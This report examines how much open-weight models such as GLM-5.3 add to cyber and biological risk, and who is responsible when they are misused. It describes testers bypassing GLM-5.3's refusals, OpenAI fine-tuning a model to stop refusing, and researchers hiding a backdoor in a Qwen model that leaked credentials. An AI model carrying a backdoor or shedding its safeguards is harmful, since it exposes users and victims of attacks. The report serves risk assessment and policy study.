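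Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published the results as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The security firm Irregular ran its own simulated attacks, which The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported. The main results for the three models were:

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Its result | Hosted models |
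|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Points on ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| GLM-5.2 | Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 28.5 (best US models) |
| Kimi K3 | Average step reached in the same attack | 17 | 28.5 (best US models) |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench flaws that it turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 (average of the best models) |
| GLM-5.3 | Complete exploits on ExploitBench, out of 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
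| GLM-5.3 | Multistage attack scenarios completed | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, in a similar but not identical test) |

Small differences between these numbers mean little. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI had measured 21.4% earlier the same month. The gap between GLM-5.3's 50 exploits and Mythos Preview's 56 could also easily be due to chance, because two equally good models would typically differ by about ten if every attempt were independent.

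It matters that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, because in April Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. However, Irregular's comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the best hosted models of September.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes two further experiments, in which researchers worked with the models. In one, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In the other, the full model spent about a day searching for unreported flaws. It found several in a browser and chained them into an exploit that could read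 files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researcher spent less than an hour on it, and the team reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

The $20 exploit used flaws that were already public, so it would work only against people who had not installed the patches, though there are usually many such people for a while after a patch comes out. The researchers were also specialists who knew what to ask for and could recognise a good answer. The experiments show that these models save experts a great deal of work, but are weaker evidence about what a beginner could do.

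The open-weight models' safeguards did little to stop the testers. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 complied with requests to develop exploits, and simple methods bypassed GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

#### What GLM-5.3 added

Under Kapoor and colleagues' fourth step, the most useful comparison is with what attackers could already get. Kimi K3 had not turned any of the 41 flaws into full control. On a separate Anthropic test, in which a model has to take control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero. So GLM-5.3 did something on these tests that earlier open-weight models had not, while the hosted models that could do it were either restricted to vetted users or protected by filters. This is fairly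 good evidence of marginal risk, although it concerns what attackers could do rather than actual attacks.

Price matters too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

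Computing power is one practical limit on misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running a modified copy of the full GLM-5.3 at a usable speed takes an enormous amount of it. Someone without a data centre would have to rent that capacity or settle for the smaller version.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in open-weight models being seen as dangerous. It sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published these findings. That interest is a better reason to question its policy conclusions than its measurements, which broadly agreed with CAISI's. CAISI sells nothing, and it had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular also recorded its strongest result yet for an openly available model.

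### Why estimates of the lag differ

Researchers often measure in months how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. They find the hosted model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model and count the time between the two releases. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

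These figures differ because they come from different tests. AISI got its lower figure from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The higher figure came from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

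How far an open-weight model lags also depends on the subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as a model four months older, but its overall ability across software, science and mathematics matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Public tests can overstate the ability of a model whose developer has trained it on similar problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test run by CAISI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which cited evaluations by two security companies, described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agent work, but it scored clearly below both in CAISI's own hacking tests.

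Testers also have to decide which hosted models to count. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.3 included American models that were available only to vetted users. Excluding those models would make GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier, but it might give a more relevant comparison for an ordinary criminal, who can't get a vetted account. The release date can also be ambiguous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to publish the weights.

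AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune them or build special tools for them, as a determined attacker could.

Because progress is uneven, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind hosted models and still be much less capable. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, yet Mythos Preview, released two months before it, scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Hosted models had just made an unusually large jump. Even an accurate estimate of the lag therefore isn't enough alone to show how dangerous the newest open-weight model is.

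### Biology

A biological attack could do far more harm than most cyberattacks, but there is much less evidence about how much open models add to the risk. The accounts Anthropic banned in 2026 over possible weapons work used Claude, a hosted model, so that case provides little evidence about open models.

Kapoor and colleagues cited two experiments from 2024 in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. But by 2025 several companies had released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help a novice.

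Knowing what to do is also different from being able to do it. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, using harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. About 5% of those with access to leading AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, so a modest benefit is possible. But the models in that trial are now more than a year old.

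#### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most thorough public attempt to measure what an open-weight release would add in biology came from OpenAI in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before publishing the weights. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

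In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it to search the web for answers to biology questions and to find mistakes they had planted in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on practice puzzles like those used in security competitions.

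Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3 on all but one of the main biology tests, and led by only one point on the other. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding what was wrong with an experiment. It was also worse than o3 at hacking, where o3 was itself far from the threshold. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field.

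The answer to the second question was less clear. The altered model generally did better in biology than the other open-weight models, but often only slightly. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

Two design choices affect that conclusion in opposite directions. OpenAI gave the extra training to its own model but not to rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds beyond them. It also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The public could not use this version, but OpenAI treated it as the upper limit of what an attacker might extract from the hosted o3. If real attackers could extract much less, a downloadable model nearly as good as o3 would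 add more than the comparison suggests. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, and none measured whether a person with the model could carry out that work.

There is less evidence about later models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. Casper and colleagues knew of no worst-case test like OpenAI's for any other leading open-weight model. Without such tests, nobody outside the companies can tell whether later releases have also added only a little in biology, or how much those additions now total.

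## Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can download the same files as attackers, so an estimate of the harm a release adds covers only one side of its effects. Researchers use the term offence-defence balance for whether a capability, once it has spread, helps attackers or defenders more. The balance depends on the capability and on who has to defend what. A model that finds flaws in software could greatly help a company that patches its servers overnight, but endanger a hospital whose scanners still run ten-year-old software.

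In July 2026 a group of technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. In a statement Anthropic published that month, Dario Amodei read the letter as claiming that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more, and wanted testing before release to settle such questions. Both sides had a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells hosted models and many technology companies build on open ones.

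### What decides the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe asked in 2020 whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) picks out two of the factors they list: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. If a spy agency already has an equally good model, a release gives it nothing new, but may give a great deal to a defender who had none. That defender then has to check that each reported flaw is real and fix it without breaking anything else, which a volunteer who maintains a popular program in the evenings can't do a hundred times a week.

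How fast the fix spreads also matters. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw was, so people who are slow to install it may temporarily be in more danger than before.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more in cyberattacks and defence, this tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of them. Attackers find 100 flaws, but defenders will have found and fixed about 10 of those, which leaves about 90 that attackers can use.

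| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix all they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws and then falls, so a model good enough to find nearly all of them would make software much safer. If defenders fix only half of what they find, every improvement in the model increases the danger and helps attackers. Whether better models will eventually favour defence therefore depends on how much defenders repair, which testing the model alone can't measure.

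The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned that attackers would gain disproportionately in the near term, because organisations had not designed their patching routines for so many flaws (IT Brew, *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026). Attackers also have other ways in, such as stolen passwords. In a 2025 Verizon report cited by IT Brew, about one incident in five began with an exploited flaw, excluding errors and misuse by insiders.

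### Why biology differs from software

A software company can send a patch around the world within minutes of writing it, but a new medicine takes far longer to reach people. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but mass vaccination did not begin until December, after trials and the start of large-scale manufacturing. Vaccines then took much longer to reach most of the world. An AI model that shortened the design stage would have saved very little of that time.

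Defending against a new virus can require clinical trials and mass vaccination, which an attacker doesn't have to carry out. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. It is uncertain whether models could help attackers this much. Novices in the laboratory trial described earlier gained little from AI, but those models were older. The Covid-19 experience is good evidence for his claim about defence. Some defences, such as masks and air filters, work against many airborne diseases and could be ready in advance, but they mostly need money and factories rather than access to AI.

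The two fields also differ in how many defenders need the model. Relatively few laboratories develop vaccines, so a provider could in principle vet them and give them hosted access. For software, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Vetting that many is much harder. The defensive case for publishing weights is therefore stronger for hacking skill than for knowledge about making viruses more dangerous.

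### Who gains most from a release?

Withholding a model mostly delays people, because many will eventually get a comparable one by another route, such as a rival's release, theft or their own development. Commey models which of three groups has to wait longest for such a substitute: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, the many defenders who look after software, or opportunists, who misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

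Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, λ per year. The chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. An immediate release gives that person the model anyway, so the capability it adds at time t is, on average,

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that person. With Commey's rates, and setting q to 1 for everyone to keep the comparison simple, a release adds the following after one year:

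| Group | Rate λ | Average wait for a substitute | Capability added after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | About 13 months | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | About 17 months | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | 0 | Never get one | 1 |

Release adds less for sophisticated adversaries than for defenders because more of the adversaries would have had a substitute by then. This is the best version of the argument that withholding mainly hurts defenders. But Commey's rates for how quickly each group finds substitutes are only illustrative, and other rates reverse the result. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, a release would add 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders. Commey's baseline also makes the model somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which narrows the gap to about 0.43 for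 adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

#### Why this does not settle the question

The figures measure capability, which people have to turn into harm or protection. Suppose one unit of capability lets defenders prevent harm worth 10, sophisticated adversaries do harm worth 6, and opportunists do harm worth 2. After adjusting for each group's access to substitutes, a release prevents harm worth about 5.0 and causes harm worth 4.3 (2.3 from sophisticated adversaries and 2 from opportunists), so it helps on balance. If opportunists could do harm worth 3 instead of 2, the release would cause harm worth 5.3 and make things worse, even though nobody's access to substitutes had changed.

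A full comparison also has to count benefits such as privacy and competition, and losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. Commey includes both and compares four policies:

- controlled access, through hosting or vetting
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before its public release
- immediate release of open weights with safeguards
- immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions

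At the baseline values, the window does best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Its ideal length in the model is 1.72 years, but the model caps windows at two years, and Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages are not the chances that each policy is right, because they depend heavily on which values Commey allowed:

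| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Middle ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the wide ranges, safeguarded open weights are best in 33.4% of cases, barely ahead of controlled access. A supporter of either policy could get a favourable percentage by choosing suitable ranges.

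The ranking depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. In the middle ranges, controlled access ranks first in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is low and 38.2% when it is high. It ranks first in 25.3% of cases when sophisticated adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they are fastest. This weakens a common argument against restriction. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an unwinnable battle and says governments should concentrate on security. That may be true of a foreign intelligence service, and if it already has an equivalent model, withholding another one harms defenders somewhat without weakening the service. But withholding may still stop less capable criminals, at least for a time.

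#### Where the model is least realistic

Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. But when a rival company publishes weights, everyone can download them on the same day, including the opportunists, who never get a substitute in the example. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in hacking, so everyone's wait may be shorter than the 13 and 17 months in the example. However, some groups may not be able to run a model as soon as it is published. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, and few small organisations have that many.

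The baseline also assumes that everyone can use a model effectively as soon as it is released. When Commey added delays, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders began using the model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Nobody has measured either delay well, but experience with patching gives some idea of how long defenders take.

### How much of a head start do defenders need?

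A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish in time. They have to get a defence into use before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Commey gives the chance of this as

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders get protection into use, λ is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part, μ ÷ (μ + λ), is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no deadline. The rest is the chance that one side or the other finishes before the window closes.

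Commey's baseline value for μ is 2.5, which means that getting a defence into use takes about five months on average. The table keeps λ at 0.95 and adds a much faster and a much slower group of defenders for comparison:

| Average time to get a defence into use | Two-week window | Four-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (μ = 26) | 62% | 96% | 96% |
| About five months (μ = 2.5) | 9% | 50% | 70% |
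| Two years (μ = 0.5) | 2% | 13% | 26% |

Extending the window eventually stops helping. At the baseline rates, even an endless window would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries would sometimes find a substitute first. Faster patching can do more than a longer wait, so Commey would tie public release to milestones, such as tested patches, rather than a date. The formula describes one typical defence and doesn't show how many people that defence would protect.

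### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began the first large effort to give defenders a model before attackers had a comparable one. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

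Patching lagged behind discovery in the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, including some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked, and the maintainers had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

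In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had an ordinary reason to withhold them, since researchers usually wait up to 90 days before describing a flaw so that people can fix it first. It also expected many more patches before that period ended.

According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic reported a total of 37,966 findings on 2 November. Its public ledger of open-source flaws listed 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

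The ledger understates what defenders repaired. Mozilla's 271 fixes exceed the ledger's total of 217, so the ledger can't include everything the partners fixed in their own code. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that another Anthropic page listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. But even 421 was less than 2% of the findings at the time.

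Many findings did not need an urgent fix, or any fix. Garrity compared how Claude and the maintainers graded the same flaws, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. When VulnCheck wrote, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. Counting findings therefore exaggerates how much Glasswing helped, and each mistaken report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

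Anthropic acknowledges the bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that in October the company said it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic then launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This should get reports to maintainers sooner, but it gives more of the checking to people who were already overloaded.

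#### Did the head start last long enough?

Anthropic said on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that Glasswing had given defenders a head start but that comparable models "have now arrived".

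Glasswing's partners had 143 days, for which Commey's formula gives a 54% chance of success at the baseline rates. Actual results seem to have varied widely. Companies that could repair their own products, such as Mozilla, fixed many flaws before comparable weights were public. Most of the open-source findings had no recorded fix. Anthropic widened the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, but many other defenders still had no access.

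Nobody knows how many attacks the programme prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and argues that this undermines the warnings about danger. The low number could also mean that patches arrived in time. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what attackers would have found by themselves.

The main obstacle for open-source projects was a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sent those people more reports without relieving the shortage, and it would have given attackers the same model. Wider access looks more useful where the person with the model can also change the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used its publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch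 more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks this went faster mainly because the companies were fixing their own software. Because they used a hosted model, the example supports broad access but doesn't show that access has to include the weights.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that the model's hacking skill had developed faster than expected and that it needed stronger safeguards first. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training, so a developer can't assume that an update to an old model won't be more dangerous than the original.

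Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. Z.ai first gave the model to selected partners. It said it had added filters and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and it promised to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. It would also audit selected open-source projects and provide model access for defensive work under a programme called Open Source Shield.

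This resembled Glasswing, but Anthropic planned to offer the public a hosted model once it had strong enough safeguards, whereas Z.ai published the full weights on 28 August. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers. After the release, its trusted-access programme could restrict only its own service. Axios noted that Z.ai had acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the downloaded model.

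Under an unusual condition in the licence, companies that sell access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially if they and their affiliates together take in more than $10 billion in twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the condition applies to services that give customers meaningful control over the model, and some end-user products are exempt. A review could make the largest cloud companies host the model more carefully, but it would not affect a criminal with a private copy. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary open-source licence without the condition.

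Two weeks was probably too short for much defensive work. Commey's formula gives defenders a 9% chance of success at the baseline rates, and even those who needed only two weeks on average would fail more than a third of the time. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but it announced this total on the day the delay began, so the figure doesn't show what the partners achieved during the delay. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay accomplished. The added safeguards were often ineffective, since Anthropic later bypassed the model's refusals in most of its tests.

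Publication gave some defenders outside Glasswing a comparable model without having to apply for access or accept a provider's filters. They still needed powerful hardware, because even the most compressed version of the full model that KIberblick lists is 217 GB.

There is also little evidence yet about attackers. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. That is mildly reassuring, but the weights had been available for less than six weeks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

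## Who is responsible when a released model is misused?

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model whose refusals someone else has removed, and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The criminal is clearly to blame. It is less clear whether the developer that published the weights, the person who removed the refusals or the website that supplied the copy should answer for it too. Five cases help to test the possible answers:

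- **Textbook:** a chemist writes a textbook, and one of its many readers uses it to make a bomb.
- **Class:** a locksmith teaches an evening class, and one student becomes a burglar.
- **Crowbar:** a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a customer who has just said he will use it to break into his neighbour's house.
- **Exploit:** a security researcher publishes a working exploit, and criminals use it against people who have not installed the patch.
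- **Model:** a developer publishes a model that is good at hacking, knowing that its refusals are easy to remove, and someone uses it to attack a hospital.

### The argument from agency

The developer's most natural defence is that somebody else did it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The person who misuses the model chooses to do so freely and knowingly.
2. A free and informed choice breaks the causal chain between earlier contributions and the harm.
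3. People are responsible only for harm that an unbroken chain connects to their own actions.
4. So the developer is not responsible for the misuse.

The second premise owes most to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. John Gardner explains their reasoning in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Causation in the Law*. Every event has countless causes, but people who ask what caused a fire want to know what was abnormal, not that there was oxygen in the room. Working backwards from the harm, they tend to stop at the first new and independent cause, such as a deliberate act. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in psychological experiments for both of Hart and Honoré's main principles, abnormality and choice.

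Suppose someone burgles a house, and the police officer who comes to investigate steals the owner's wallet. The officer would not have been there without the burglary, but a court would probably not hold the burglar responsible for the stolen wallet. Britain's highest court relied on a similar idea in *R v Kennedy* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who took it and died. The judges quashed his manslaughter conviction because the man had made a free and informed choice to inject himself.

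The first premise is true of most criminals, but not of everyone who does harm with a model. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model, which then disclosed a project's credentials when triggered. Someone who ran that model in good faith would not have chosen to leak anything.

The second premise is doubtful as a general rule. The burglary remains one of the causes of the theft, and as Gardner points out, it is hard to see why the officer's contribution should remove the burglar's. Courts don't always treat a later person's choice as removing an earlier person's responsibility. In the *Dorset Yacht* case (1970), young offenders on a supervised trip damaged some yachts, and the judges held that the government could be liable because the offenders' actions were too predictable to break the chain of causation.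 *Kennedy* also differs from most misuse of AI because the man who died had chosen to take the risk, while the hospital's patients had not.

The third premise is false as it stands. If one person pays another to commit a murder, the killer chooses freely, but the law still holds the payer responsible as an accomplice. A defender of the developer could add an exception for people who encourage a crime or knowingly help with it. Under the amended argument, the chemist and the locksmith are not responsible but the shopkeeper is, which seems right. Whether the developer is responsible then depends on what "knowingly" means.

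### What could the developer foresee?

*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), a paper on military uses of civilian AI, argues that responsibility extends to what a person could reasonably have foreseen. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. Developers know that people will use AI in many ways, so the paper assigns them some initial responsibility even for uses they never wanted. They may be able to discharge it by taking steps to make those uses less likely. In *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* (Upworthy Science), the philosopher Heather Douglas calls it negligent not to think about plausible side effects, and reckless to recognise them and do nothing.

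Blaming everyone who can foresee misuse would be too broad, since the chemist and the locksmith can also foresee that somebody will misuse what they teach. The shopkeeper knows which customer plans a crime and what the crime is, while the developer knows only that some of its millions of users will almost certainly commit crimes. Car makers likewise know that some drivers will crash. People expect them to fit good brakes, but don't blame them for every drunk driver. Statistical knowledge seems a good reason to require precautions, and a weaker reason to blame the developer for each crime.

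*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. It finds causality and knowledge the hardest to establish for AI developers, partly because systems that learn can be unpredictable. Unpredictability is a weak excuse for a developer that measured its model's hacking ability before release. It should not excuse a developer that skipped the tests either, because that would reward developers for not testing.

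A developer's responsibility also depends on what it learns after release. A hosted provider that discovers a customer planning an attack is, like the shopkeeper, complicit if it does nothing. The developer of an open-weight model will probably never discover such a plan because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, developers can't trace how people use the weights. But it knowingly gave up the means of finding out, so the fairest time to judge its conduct is when it decides to publish.

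### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Moral philosophers usually distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and most think doing harm is harder to justify. Supplying a tool fits neither description well. If someone uses a released model to attack a hospital, the developer did not carry out the attack, but it did more than stand by. Philippa Foot drew the line between starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events and letting one run its course. On her view, someone who removes an obstacle from the path of an existing danger merely allows the harm.

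Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, argue that enabling is a third category. They tested how people judge it with stories about a man named John and a cart that rolls downhill and injures Tom. In one experiment, 240 Americans each read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. The average ratings were:

| What John does | John knows that Tom will be injured | John could not have known |
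|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Puts down a rock that stops Tom getting away | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped the cart | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Fails to put a rock in the cart's way | 4.27 | 2.63 |

When John knew the danger, people thought he owed about as much for moving a rock as for pushing the cart. When he could not have known, they treated moving a rock like failing to help. So John's knowledge affected what he owed much more when he enabled the harm by moving a rock than when he pushed the cart himself.

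Someone who removes a model's refusals is rather like John removing the rock. The stories match the developer's situation less closely, because nobody in them supplies a tool and no third person chooses to hurt Tom. The ratings also record people's opinions, which may be mistaken.

In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), Christian Barry argues that a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship contributes to the terror that follows, and that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is a particularly bad way of contributing. Other philosophers class enabling harm as a form of allowing it and judge it less severely. On either view, the developer still has to justify releasing the model, since even allowing serious harm needs a good reason when preventing it would be easy.

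### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), define complicity as a secondary causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Bank robbers who carry out a shared plan are more than accomplices, because each of them commits the robbery. Someone who only forgives the robbers afterwards is usually not an accomplice, because they contributed nothing to the robbery.

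Complicity comes in degrees. A summary of their book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the accomplice's blame as

(R × B × C) + (R × S),

where R is the accomplice's responsibility for the contribution, B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much the accomplice contributes, and S is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but R is zero and so is the blame.

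Developers rarely want anyone to attack a hospital, so S is normally zero for them and only the first half of the formula applies. Suppose that B is 10 for a burglary and 100 for the hospital attack, and that C is 0.3 in each case. The shopkeeper knows the plan, so R is 1, but the locksmith and the developer have only statistical knowledge, so let R be 0.2 for them. The locksmith's blame is then 0.6, the shopkeeper's is 3 and the developer's is 6.

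These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such things precisely, but they illustrate how a very serious harm can make up for vague knowledge. That may be why people expect more care from someone who sells explosives than from someone who sells crowbars. C rises if the contribution is essential, close to the crime or hard to reverse. The developer of a downloadable model is further from the crime than the shopkeeper, but the developer's contribution is harder to reverse, because released weights cannot be recalled, whereas a shopkeeper who regrets a sale can still call the police.

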